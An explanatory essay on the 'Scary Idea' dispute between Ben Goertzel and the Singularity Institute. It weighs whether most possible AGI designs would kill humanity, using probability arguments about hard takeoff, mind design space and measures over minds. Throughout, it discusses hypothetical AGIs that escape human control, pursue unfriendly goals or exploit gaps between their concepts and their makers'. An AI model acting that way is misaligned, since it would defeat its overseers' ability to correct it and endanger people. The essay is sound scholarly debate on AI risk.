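# The "Scary Idea" dispute: would most possible AGI designs be lethal?

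## What was the "Scary Idea" dispute, and how did it start?

The "Scary Idea" is Ben Goertzel's name for the claim that developing advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. An AGI is a machine that can learn and reason across the range of tasks that humans can do. Goertzel, who was trying to build one himself, attributed the idea to people around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit. In a blog post of 29 October 2010, he explained why he did not believe it. People sympathetic to the institute answered him, and the argument has continued on and off since.

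Both sides thought AGI was likely within the century, would transform the world, and might kill everyone. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute by 2012, listed these as apparent agreements at the start of the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). The two sides disagreed about how likely AGI was to kill everyone, and about whether anyone should start building it before having a theory of how to prevent that.

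### The institute and the builder

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Its central project was what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, an AGI designed so that its goals stay good for humans even as it improves itself. In a March 2010 blog post, Goertzel (2010) interpreted Yudkowsky's "Friendly" as "provably beneficial", and much of the October dispute was about the word "provably". According to Goertzel, the institute's researchers were doing no practical AGI work at the time because they wanted the safety theory first.

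Much of the reason for that order was a scenario called a hard takeoff, in which an AGI repeatedly improves its own design and goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence too fast for people to intervene. If that can happen, people may never get to correct a mistake in the first AGI's goals. Someone who doesn't expect a hard takeoff can treat AGI more like ordinary engineering, expecting the first systems to be weak and flawed and people to learn from them.

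Goertzel took the engineering view. In 2010 he was 43 and headed Novamente LLC, an AI company that had spun some of its code out into OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. He had been refining the design behind OpenCog since about 1996, partly at an earlier company, Webmind, which had a 45-person AGI research team. He planned to build what he called an AGI toddler, a system with roughly a small child's general intelligence that would operate in a virtual world or a robot body, and then to teach it, study it and build further from there. He was open about his timetable, which assumed that people really tried. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he told that year's Singularity Summit he had given a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now had seven years left.

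The Singularity Summit was the institute's own conference, and Goertzel was close to being an insider there. He had known Yudkowsky since the late 1990s. In his October 2025 essay *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalled that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade the company to slow down or perhaps stop. On the same visit, by Goertzel's account, Yudkowsky showed off Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI. Goertzel was remembering a meeting from 25 years earlier, and Yudkowsky might tell it differently. Yudkowsky also wrote a chapter for *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book Goertzel edited and credits with popularizing the term.

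In 2008 the institute and Novamente jointly provided the seed money for OpenCog, and Goertzel became the institute's Director of Research. The title was mostly nominal. Goertzel (2010) explained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. The collaboration faded after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the institute's leader. The institute decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. In his 2025 essay he remembered the job as "Head of Research" and placed it in the early 2000s. The 2010 account is probably right, since he wrote it soon after the events and tied the title to specific funding.

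### A post about money

On 10 October 2010, nearly three weeks before the Scary Idea post, Goertzel (2010) published *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?* on his blog. He had just finished drafting a 900-page book about his design, and the post was mostly a budget. He bet that he could build a toddler-level AI with 33 people in five years. This would cost about $5 million a year, or $25 million in all, but perhaps only $10 million if he based the work outside the United States and hired more of the staff there. Rich people he had spoken to were interested but not confident enough to fund it. If they asked an AI expert at the local university, he wrote, they would more likely than not hear that human-level AI was centuries off. He thought persuading them would take a demonstration striking enough to serve as an "AGI Sputnik". He called the goal beneficial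 and the plan ethical without arguing for either.

Some readers who replied were relieved that Goertzel had no money. One was "quite glad" of it, arguing that Friendly AI remained unsolved and that further work on a self-improving system would only bring the end of the world closer. A commenter also asked whether Goertzel realised that people had to get AGI exactly right the first time or lose the future. Goertzel replied that he had never seen anything resembling a rigorous argument for this view, which he called paranoid, and asked for a link to a solid case. The commenter sent links to Yudkowsky's writing on human values and hoped Goertzel would change his mind or else remain unsuccessful. The commenter apologised for wishing failure on anyone's life's work, but thought humanity's existence "a bit more important".

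Goertzel later quoted a comment by a user called nick012000, who argued that even if Goertzel were 99.9% sure that Yudkowsky was wrong, there would still be a 0.1% chance of six billion people dying. That amounts to six million expected deaths, so the commenter concluded that going ahead with an AGI with that risk would be morally equivalent to committing the Holocaust.

Joel Pitt, an OpenCog developer, answered that about 50 million people die every year anyway, so by the same calculation an AGI that could prevent half of those deaths would save more people than it was expected to kill. Goertzel objected that the commenter had turned a probability, maybe a low one, into a certainty. The figure of six million is correct as an expected number of deaths, but it starts from a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. Someone who thinks the risk is that small believes that AGI will almost certainly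 *not* kill everyone, which is close to the opposite of the Scary Idea. Goertzel noticed this too, and complained that his arguments with the institute's supporters always ended up here. He said they started by promising an argument that doom was nearly certain, and when he pressed them for it, they pointed out that he couldn't be sure of avoiding doom.

Goertzel later described his comments field as "swamped" with people who thought building AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everybody, and who therefore hoped he would fail. A handful of people in the thread did express these views, but some of the harshest comments were unrelated to extinction and came from a former contributor who thought OpenCog was badly run. Goertzel also reported similar private emails, which nobody else can check. He granted that the person who made the Holocaust comparison probably had no direct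 affiliation with the institute. So although the thread provoked Goertzel's post, it is weak evidence of what the institute itself believed.

Other readers were friendlier. One wrote that they had heard only the institute's side and had been starting to go along with it, but that the discussion had made them more critical. Another, Bo, thought Goertzel was the most formidable critic of the institute they had come across and urged him to set out his refutation properly. Goertzel said he was too busy to refute everyone who disagreed with him, but would try to write something if Bo sent a brief list of the key points. Over the next couple of weeks, several people emailed him asking for the same thing, and on 29 October he gave in.

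### Two versions of the same idea

Goertzel defined the Scary Idea in two different ways in that post. Near the top, he gave a rough version in which, if "I or anybody else actively trying to build advanced AGI succeeds", then "we're highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race." A few paragraphs later, he gave a more careful version, which applied only to "progressing toward advanced AGI without a design for 'provably non-dangerous AGI'", or for something closely analogous, such as the institute's Friendly AI. In this version, doing that was "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race."

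Taken literally, the wording about success means that anyone who builds advanced AGI will probably kill everyone, even with a flawless safety proof. It would be odd for the institute to believe this, since it hoped somebody would build a Friendly AI. The wording about proof implies that getting a safe design first could avert the disaster. Goertzel may have meant "actively trying" to refer only to the people working on AGI in 2010. None of them, including him, had a proof, so on that reading the two versions mean much the same thing. Still, anyone who quotes only the opening version presents a far more hopeless view than the one he spent the rest of the post disputing.

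The versions also differ over when the danger starts. If it comes only from succeeding, a half-finished or failed project does no harm, but if it comes from making progress without a safe design, even a modest toddler-level AGI project contributes to it. Goertzel drew the stricter conclusion, writing that a person who fully accepted the Scary Idea should not work on practical AGI projects or even publish theoretical papers on how to build AGI, and should look for a provably safe design instead.

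Both versions include "highly likely", which was the part he objected to. Later in the same post he used the stronger phrase "almost sure to kill us all". He acknowledged that many people had put the idea in many ways and that he was only attempting a fair approximation, so none of these sentences is the institute's own. Neither are the four premises, about random minds, human values and hard takeoffs, from which he reconstructed the argument for the idea.

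### What Goertzel granted, and what he wanted to do

He wrote that AGI development carried significant risks, and he agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that AGI was a potential "existential risk", one that in the worst case could wipe out humanity. He called the ethics of AGI "a Very Important Problem". He also thought a hard takeoff was possible, but he denied that anyone had shown by argument that it was likely, and he said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He was much more worried about nasty people getting hold of early AGIs and using them for mass destruction.

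He also thought that waiting would do harm. People die every day of diseases that an advanced AGI might help to cure, and other dangerous technologies were being developed whether or not anybody built AGI. He replied to the Holocaust comparison that if you avoid creating beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns, "then you're killing my grandma". It's a joke, but like the remark it answers, it treats a possible effect of AGI as certain.

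His alternative was to build early-stage systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and video game characters, and to study their ethics along with their cognition until this produced a solid theory. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on to a superhuman AGI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technologies in check. Anyone who accepts the Scary Idea will think this plan goes wrong at the first step, because an early system might rapidly become superhuman before anyone had finished studying it.

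### What followed

The argument spread to other sites almost at once, and then returned at long intervals.

- 30 October 2010: Within about a day, readers of Less Wrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's followers gathered, were arguing over the post in a thread headed *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). On 1 November a member followed it with a separate post, "What I would like the SIAI to publish".
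- End of October 2010: The economist Robin Hanson, in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, sided with neither camp. He doubted that one machine would suddenly take over the world but expected machines with values unlike ours all the same.
- 13 January 2012: Muehlhauser and Goertzel began their written dialogue.
- February 2012: Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, gave the middle course a journal version. They thought a guarantee of Friendliness unlikely to be possible, and looked for something between throttling AGI development and plunging ahead recklessly.
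- 1 October 2025: Goertzel published his response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He wrote that his 2010 post had "largely the same upshot".

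## What argument did Goertzel reconstruct, and does it hold together?

Goertzel pieced the argument for the Scary Idea together himself, from conversations with people around the institute and from what they had written online. In plain words, his four premises were:

1. A mind picked at random from all the minds that could exist would very rarely be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might not be good enough, and would probably soon drift into having little or no respect for them.
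3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI becomes intelligent enough, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from an AGI without a provably Friendly design will very probably produce one that doesn't respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible", though he wasn't convinced. He wondered whether enough real-world intelligence might give an AGI a sense of connectedness with the universe that would make it reluctant to squash other sentient beings, but he was no more certain of this than of its opposite. He agreed much less with the other three premises and had seen no careful argument for them. He thought human value was fairly robust, since it has changed throughout history and already takes many forms. He couldn't put odds on a hard takeoff.

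He also had no strong sense of how a takeoff from an unproven AGI would turn out. He expected the outcome to depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems. But his answer was about an AGI that was "apparently but not provably human-friendly", while the premise covers every unproven AGI, including carelessly built ones. An AGI that looks friendly is presumably safer than the average unproven one, so you could agree with him about his own project and still accept the premise for most others.

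The fragility of value is the only premise Goertzel leaned towards calling false. He mostly thought nobody knew whether the others were true. That uncertainty is reason enough to reject "highly likely", but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

### Multiplying the steps

Goertzel joined the premises into a short argument: an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture will probably have a hard takeoff, "and then probably" this will lead to a superhuman AGI whose design doesn't suit human values well enough. He thought the reasoning made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. It mostly does, but two probable steps don't necessarily make the conclusion "highly likely". If each "probably" means 60%, the chance of both is only 36%.

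It helps to write the steps out. Suppose somebody builds an advanced AGI without a proof that it is Friendly. For everyone to die in the way Goertzel described, there has to be a hard takeoff, the resulting AGI has to have goals that don't favour humans, and its pursuit of those goals has to kill everyone. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

P(extinction through a takeoff) = P(takeoff) × P(bad goals, given a takeoff) × P(extinction, given a takeoff and bad goals)

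With made-up numbers, a pessimist who thinks each step is 90% likely gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, while someone who gives a takeoff a 30% chance and each later step a 50% chance gets 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075. A 7.5% chance of human extinction is horrifying, but it isn't "highly likely". For the overall probability to reach 90%, each step has to be about 96.5% likely.

Goertzel's wording makes the conclusion even harder to reach, because he described a hard takeoff as only "fairly likely". If that means 70%, the argument can't support more than a 70% chance of extinction, even for someone who is certain about everything that follows a takeoff. A believer in the Scary Idea would presumably start with a higher figure.

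The product also leaves out the possibility that an AGI causes extinction without a hard takeoff. To include it, we add the chance of no hard takeoff times the chance of extinction in that case. If the person who arrived at 7.5% also thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction if there is no hard takeoff, that adds 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5%, for a total of 11%.

One way to get there is through misuse, which worried Goertzel more than takeoffs did. A commenter on the Less Wrong thread *Ben Goertzel* asked whether this was different from the Scary Idea, since there would always be at least one idiot who went ahead. Another replied that fearing people will someday use nuclear weapons to overthrow civilization is different from fearing that a nuclear reaction will set fire to the atmosphere. You can try to control who has the weapons, but to prevent the fire you have to stop anyone from ever starting the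 reaction. The argument Goertzel reconstructed is about the second kind of danger.

Commenters in the same thread were also confused about what the probabilities assumed. One cited a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks that put the existential risk from machine intelligence at 5%, and contrasted it with a 2005 estimate by Yudkowsky that the commenter found highly overconfident. Another pointed out that the 5% was the chance that people create AI *and* it is unfriendly, whereas Yudkowsky had estimated the chance that it would be unfriendly if Goertzel's company, Novamente, finished first. Both estimates could be right. If the people polled gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving in the period they had in mind, their 5% would imply a 50% chance of disaster once it arrived.

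The same distinction matters for Goertzel's project. Suppose the pessimist's 73% is correct, but Goertzel's team has only a 1% chance of building an advanced AGI. Then his project has about a 0.7% chance of ending the human race this way. You can believe the Scary Idea and still expect most AGI projects to hurt nobody, because they will fail to build an advanced AGI.

### What supports what

The premise about unproven designs nearly restates the Scary Idea. The conclusion follows from it if a takeoff will probably happen and we assume that an AGI with no respect for humans' right to exist will end up killing them all. Anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt this premise for much the same reasons, so it can do little to persuade them. The support has to come from the other three premises.

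The takeoff premise supports the takeoff step and also explains why nobody could intervene. The random-minds and fragile-value premises both support the step about bad goals. The step from bad goals to extinction has little support of its own beyond a parenthesis in the random-minds premise, where Goertzel mentioned that an unfriendly mind might ignore us and be willing to "repurpose our molecules for its own ends".

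Refuting one premise would not necessarily defeat the Scary Idea, though a commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread thought that refuting any one of them would. Random minds and fragile value are separate reasons to expect bad goals. The first applies to AGIs whose goals are nothing like ours, and the second to AGIs whose goals come close. If human value were robust, an AGI with completely alien goals would still be just as dangerous. Refuting the takeoff premise would defeat this version of the argument, though slower routes to extinction would remain.

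Another commenter thought that some version of the premise about unproven designs followed from the premises about random minds and fragile value, unless researchers would unconsciously keep their AGI within the safe parts of the space of possible minds. The commenter doubted that Goertzel could believe this. But Goertzel didn't need to believe it, because he was proposing to keep AGI there deliberately. That might not work, and the two sides disagreed mostly about whether it would.

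### From random minds to a real project

Goertzel's standard reply, which he repeated in his dialogue with Muehlhauser, was that nobody was trying to build a random mind. He said there that he wanted an AGI with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like design, which people would raise in a caring way and integrate into society. To get from "random minds are rarely friendly" to "this project will probably kill everyone", you need some reason to think that people who carefully try to build a friendly AGI will still probably fail. The number of possible unfriendly minds isn't enough on its own to show that.

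One commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread argued from ordinary software that programs nearly always have bugs in the parts nobody has tested, because people are bad at predicting what complex programs will do. The commenter therefore expected a self-improving AGI to have bugs in the "not killing us all" parts unless somebody had specifically tested it for safety. When someone asked whether the AGI could fix its own bugs, the commenter answered that its bug-fixing ability might have bugs too, and that the AGI might not agree with its makers about what counted as a bug.

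This is more relevant than a random draw, because it is about programs that people actually write. But the argument is incomplete, because most bugs make a program crash or give silly answers, and an AGI that keeps crashing won't take over the world. A dangerous bug would have to leave the AGI extremely competent while changing its goals.

*[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, which came after the dialogue, was a more detailed attempt. Its author, whom a commenter called Kaj, was working for the institute at the time. Kaj granted that Goertzel had "a valid complaint" about random minds, but tried to show that even an AGI built and raised as Goertzel proposed would have a very large chance of being unfriendly.

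Kaj began by assuming that people will eventually lose control of the AGI's goals and behaviour. Its makers must give it the right goals before then, which means defining both what they intend and the concepts they use to express it. But nobody can fully define even common-sense concepts, and an AGI that doesn't share human habits of learning would probably learn them wrong. Its makers couldn't reliably check for mistakes, because they would have trouble reading its concepts. The AGI might then exploit any difference between its concepts and ours, probably with catastrophic results. Kaj thought that an AGI with most of its concepts right but a different definition of "time" might destroy humanity.

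A commenter asked why an AGI with the goal "Make people happy" wouldn't work out what people had meant. Kaj compared the AGI's programming to hunger. People get hungry without first working out why hunger evolved and deciding whether they agree with that purpose. Similarly, an AGI could fully understand its makers' intentions without changing its goals. Another reader, judging the draft as a theoretical computer scientist, thought it was an informal discussion with numbered paragraphs and wanted a definition of AGI at the start.

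That reader was right about the informality, but Kaj did give a reason why careful people might fail, which is the kind of premise Goertzel's reconstruction lacked. That reason may not be strong enough to justify "very large chance." Kaj also concluded only that the AGI would probably be unfriendly, which is a weaker claim than that it would kill everyone.

### Unfriendly, harmful and lethal

Commenters in the *Ben Goertzel* thread often conflated the claims that an AGI won't optimize for human values, that it will harm people, and that it will kill everyone. One argued that it would be arbitrary to expect a superintelligence to optimize for our specific values, out of everything it might optimize for, and took the Scary Idea to mean that something else would most likely happen. Another objected that there was "a lot of wiggle room" between this and the end of the human race. They wrote that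 the human race isn't so fragile that it needs the care of a god made in its own image to survive. The first commenter conceded that they had described only one aspect of Goertzel's Scary Idea.

The objection is correct. An AGI that spent all its time on mathematics in a single data centre wouldn't be optimizing for human values, and it might never bother anybody. An AGI could also do extreme harm without causing extinction. One commenter listed outcomes they would accept from building an AGI, including one in which it killed everyone except the commenter and "a few tame humans".

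Goertzel's summary has the same problem. He wrote that most possible designs don't fit human values well enough "to make humans happy and keep humans around". An AGI could easily do one without the other, so even if most designs wouldn't make us happy, it doesn't follow that most would get rid of us.

A reply to Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016) made a related complaint about another version of the argument, which says unfriendly AI is a critical problem because AGI isn't automatically nice, does harmful things by default and can become very powerful. The reply's author called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since humanity isn't automatically nice either. The author thought Yudkowsky needed a premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being *dangerously* un-nice, and found this plausible only because many governments would build such AIs on purpose. This is a bit unfair to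 Yudkowsky, who had also included harm by default. But the proposed premise, though a good reason to be careful, is much weaker than the claim that extinction is probable.

### Did he describe the argument fairly?

Commenters in the *Ben Goertzel* thread disagreed about whether Goertzel's summary was accurate. One found it "completely congruent" with what they had been reading on Less Wrong, and thought it odd that Goertzel claimed he'd had to construct it himself. Another thought Goertzel had the fragility premise wrong, because the main difficulty was getting human values into an AGI rather than stopping them from drifting afterwards.

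Another commenter questioned the word "provably". They had the impression that Yudkowsky wanted people to put off building AGI until they understood morality and human values well enough, much as a good programmer tries to understand a large program before patching it. In this commenter's view, the mathematical proofs were mainly for the AGI to use in checking that changes to its own code wouldn't change its values. Goertzel had complained that people rarely clarified what "provably" meant. He guessed it might mean that safety followed from mathematical arguments plus assumptions that some responsible party found reasonable.

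A commenter suspected that no one at the institute might actually believe the Scary Idea. But in Muehlhauser and Goertzel, Muehlhauser called it "a commonly held view" there. Goertzel also recalled that Anna Salamon, who later co-wrote a paper with Muehlhauser for the institute, had told a 2010 class at Rutgers University that a superhuman AGI without an explicit Friendliness theory was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked her why, she gave the argument about random minds. He was paraphrasing from memory, but his account suggests that he didn't invent the conclusion or the premise about random minds.

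Goertzel's summary is less reliable on fragility and proof. The word "provably" matters more to the argument, because it determines which projects the Scary Idea applies to. If it means a mathematical guarantee, the idea applied to every AGI project in 2010, and perhaps applies to every possible one. If it means understanding human values well enough before going ahead, some project might eventually meet that standard, and the two sides would be arguing about how much understanding is enough and whether anyone can get it without first building early AGIs.

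## What does the size of the space of possible minds show?

Goertzel's premise about random minds comes from an idea that Yudkowsky had been using for years. Yudkowsky called the set of all possible minds "mind design space" and pictured the human race as a tiny dot in it. He gave the "width" of this space its own heading in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes (Yudkowsky 2006), and returned to it in 2008 in the finished chapter and a blog post. He mostly used the idea to argue for something more modest than the conclusion many people have drawn from it, which is that a newly built mind will probably be unfriendly.

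### What Yudkowsky inferred

In *Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) first explains why people are so alike. He imagines a biological adaptation that needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. If the genes are independent, only one organism in 1,024, or (1/2)¹⁰, has all ten. Natural selection has little effect on an adaptation that hardly ever works, so complicated machinery has to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. This is why people everywhere have the same basic emotions, and why you can often guess what someone will do by imagining yourself in their place.

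There's no reason to expect that trick to work on an AI. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than you have with a petunia, since you and the petunia at least share some of the molecular machinery in your cells. People try the trick anyway. He cited a 1996 experiment in which Barrett and Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they still pictured Uncomp as rather like a person. He concluded that the enormous size of mind design space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

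In the blog post *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered only the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. Any one of these two to the trillionth power minds could falsify a claim that all of them do something, or confirm a claim that at least one does. So he told readers not to say that all minds do something, or that no minds do.

This warning against overconfidence applies to pessimists too, since "every AGI would kill us" is a claim about all minds. In the chapter, Yudkowsky treated both the prediction that AIs will attack with robot armies and the prediction that they will cure cancer as things that storytellers say. He also listed arguments that go from what an AI could do to what it will do, including the argument that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity and therefore we shouldn't build it. He thought this argument, on its own, lacked a reason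 to expect that the AI would want to wipe out humanity.

He also thought a small target could still be hit. Only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange a Toyota Corolla's atoms would produce a working car, but Toyota makes Corollas. He used this example to explain what he called an optimization process, a system that hits small targets in large search spaces. He wanted someone to hit the friendly part of mind design space in the same way, by choosing one design they understood well enough to trust.

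The chapter's probability claim is about people who lack that understanding. Yudkowsky wrote that wishful thinking creates a "burden of improbability", because every detail you hope for makes your prediction less likely to come true. A civil engineer overcomes this burden by using a rigorous theory to choose a bridge design that will stand up, but someone who merely hopes their AGI will turn out nice has done nothing to overcome it. This is a reason to worry about careless projects, and about careful ones whose builders overestimate their understanding, but it doesn't give a probability that either will go wrong.

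### How the warning became a probability

Other people wrote as though they could infer from the size of the space what a new mind would probably be like. Members of the forum Less Wrong wrote most of its wiki entry on mind design space in 2009, about a year before Goertzel's post. The version at the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site, lists things you can safely assume about a random human, such as having emotions and speaking a language, and says these "can't be expected to be shared by a random alien or AI". You could read this as the old warning that you can't assume an AI has human traits, or as a claim that a random AI probably lacks them.

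Goertzel's reconstruction was less ambiguous because its AGI has an architecture "drawn from the vast majority of mind-architectures", meaning the unfriendly ones. The word "drawn" matters because, as Goertzel repeatedly replied, nobody was trying to build a random mind.

A counting argument is an inference that an outcome is likely because more of the possibilities lead to it. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger SE Gyges accused Yudkowsky's institute of relying on one from the start, and compared it to the creationist argument that evolution could never find a working protein because so few possible proteins work. Gyges conceded that the 2008 post didn't explicitly say that anyone would draw a mind at random. But the institute later warned that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" wouldn't do anything we would find worthwhile with the galaxy, and Gyges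 called this evidence "pretty conclusive". (A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them.)

The sentence only describes what would happen *if* the utility function were random, so it isn't a probability claim about the AIs that people build. You could agree with it and still be relaxed about an AGI whose makers chose its goals with care. Gyges has better evidence in another passage, which says a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". That is a probability claim about AIs that people build, but because it covers every kind of training, it needs an argument about training, which can't be derived from a count of possible minds.

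The idea can even support a hopeful conclusion. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on an explainer site that Yudkowsky helped start, allows that most minds may share some property, but concludes that if we don't like the property, we can maybe find an unusual mind that lacks it. By this reasoning, if most minds are unfriendly, we should look for one that isn't.

### Why "most minds" needs a measure

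A claim about all minds that can be described in a trillion bits has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, but that doesn't make it almost certainly false. A commenter on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* gave the example of the halting problem, which is to work out, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the claim that no trillion-bit mind solves the halting problem is true despite having that many chances to be false. The commenter thought the arithmetic was fine for a property that depends on a single bit of a mind's description, but not for more complicated properties, which presumably include friendliness.

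Yudkowsky said only that mind design space contains minds with almost any *logically consistent* property. That is enough to support the claim that unfriendly minds are possible. The claim that *most* minds are unfriendly also needs a measure, a rule that gives each region of a space a weight. For a bag of 90 red balls and 10 blue ones, the obvious measure gives every ball the same weight, so most of the balls are red. There's no obvious measure for minds, partly because it isn't clear what to count. Another commenter on the post complained that Yudkowsky hadn't said what counts as a mind, and Yudkowsky himself was unsure whether to include AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent.

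You can't give every mind the same weight either. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated all minds as software and argued that there are infinitely many. Probabilities must add up to one, but equal weights on infinitely many minds add up to infinity if each weight is positive and to zero if each is zero. Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits avoids this problem, but the answer might then depend on where you set the limit.

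Even when every possible mind can be given equal weight, those weights may have nothing to do with which minds get built. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a mind is friendly only if 100 yes-or-no features are all right. If someone sets each feature by flipping a coin, the chance of getting all of them right is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If someone instead gets each feature right 99% of the time, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance rises because the builder is better at avoiding unfriendly minds, even though there are as many of them as before.

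A 63% chance of failure is still dreadful if failure means extinction, so the example shouldn't reassure anyone. The result also depends heavily on the builder's skill. If the chance of getting each feature right is 90%, the chance of success falls to about 1 in 38,000, and at 99.9% it rises to about 90%.

These figures assume that mistakes in different features are independent. Suppose instead that a single mechanism produces all 100 features, and gets them all right 99% of the time and all wrong otherwise. Each feature is still right 99% of the time, but the chance of a friendly mind is now 99% too. The real probability depends on how the builder makes the mind and which mistakes tend to happen together, and you can't work out either from the number of possible minds, 2¹⁰⁰.

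### Bertrand's paradox

People who don't know how the builder chooses a design can use an old rule called the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule works well for dice, but the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that it can give several answers to one question.

Draw a circle with a radius of 1 and put an equilateral triangle inside it, with its corners on the circle. Now pick a chord at random, a chord being a straight line that joins two points on the circle. How likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? You can reason in at least three ways:

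- **Pick the ends at random.** Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The three corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end lands on the arc opposite. The probability is 1/3.
- **Pick the distance from the centre at random.** Each side of the triangle is 1/2 away from the centre, and longer chords are closer. A distance chosen evenly between 0 and 1 is less than 1/2 half the time, so the probability is 1/2.
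- **Pick the midpoint at random.** The chord is longer than a side only if its midpoint falls inside a smaller circle with a radius of 1/2. That circle has a quarter of the area of the big one, so the probability is 1/4.

Each calculation is correct, and each treats all values of some quantity as equally likely. They disagree because chords whose ends are spread evenly don't have evenly spread midpoints. The answer depends on how you pick the chord, so "at random" has no definite meaning until you specify the method. If you scatter long straws all over a floor with a small circle drawn on it, about half of those that cross the circle will make long chords. If you throw darts evenly at the circle and use them as midpoints, only about a quarter will.

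In 2026 an online essay used the paradox against counting arguments about AI. It compared the problem to flat maps of the world, on which Greenland can look nearly as big as Africa, though Africa is about 14 times bigger. Describing minds by their goals and then counting the goals also means choosing a kind of map, and the size of the friendly region may depend on that choice. In the example with 100 features, the chance of a friendly mind is 50% if you are indifferent between "friendly" and "unfriendly", but 8 × 10⁻³¹ if you are indifferent between the two settings of each feature, even though the minds are the same.

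A commenter asked the essay's author whether being this ignorant meant giving a 50% chance that a superintelligence would spend its time building anime catgirls. The author said no, because not knowing how an AI's goals come about doesn't justify 50% or any other number. The commenter then offered an imaginary bet in which you win a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and lose one cent if it does. Anyone who would take it seems to have some rough probability in mind. The author more or less accepted this. I think this was the right concession, since people who have to decide whether to build an AGI can't decline to bet. But the probability they use can be vague, and it doesn't have to come from counting possible minds.

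### What if simpler minds weigh more?

In 2010, some people had already noticed that possible minds might not all matter equally. In the Less Wrong thread about Goertzel's post, a reader quoted with approval the view that mind design space obviously contains every combination of intelligence and empathy. Someone replied that it does contain all those points, "but some weird points are weighted much less heavily". This is a good reply, but it leaves open which points are weird. A superintelligence that cares only about paperclips is extremely weird from a human point of view, but from any other, the weird one might be the superintelligence that cares about friendship, jokes and not being bored.

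One way to make weirdness precise is to weight each mind by the length of its description. You write the shortest program that produces the mind, count its bits, and halve the weight for every bit:

weight = 2^(−length in bits)

This measure is less arbitrary than it may look. Suppose that a computer reads a program until the program ends and ignores whatever comes after. Among all strings of a trillion bits, a fraction 2⁻⁵⁰ begin with any particular 50-bit program, and a fraction 2⁻⁶⁰ begin with any particular 60-bit program. So if every string has the same weight, a mind specified by a 50-bit program has 1,024 times as much weight as one specified by a 60-bit program.

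Suppose two superintelligences differ only in their goals. One wants what humans value, which takes 100 bits to describe, and the other wants paperclips, which takes 50 bits. (Both numbers are far too small, but they keep the arithmetic easy.) If you count the two minds equally, the friendly one has half the weight. If you weight them by description length, the paperclip mind gets 2⁵⁰ times as much weight, and the friendly one's share drops to about one in a quadrillion.

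But the length of a description depends on the language. Suppose another programming language already has a word for what humans value, so that describing the friendly goal takes only 20 bits, while paperclips still take 50. The friendly mind then has 2³⁰ times the weight of the paperclip mind, which is all but about a billionth of the total. By a theorem, the shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by no more than a fixed number of bits, whatever is being described, but that number can be large. In this example, the description of the friendly goal shrank by 80 bits, or only ten characters of ordinary text, and the result changed from near-certain doom to near-certain safety.

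Readers of Yudkowsky's blog post argued about nearly the same question. A commenter who had worked at the Singularity Institute for a year thought paperclips would be *harder* to specify than human values. The commenter argued that an AI could look for things in the universe that pursue goals, find humans among them and work out what they want, whereas paperclips depend on human history plus "a whole bunch of random cultural stuff". Someone else thought a paperclip's shape would take about a hundred bytes to specify, and another reader replied, "A hundred bytes in what language?" Another wrote a short recipe in English, with the length of the wire, the alloy and the position of each bend, but it assumes that the AI already understands English.

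The commenter from the institute still thought that an AI that fills the universe with something less arbitrary than paperclips, such as very large numbers, would be easier to build than a friendly one. That seems plausible to me, because weighting by description length favours simple goals, and human values are probably not simple in any language not designed around them.

### Do nearly all measures agree?

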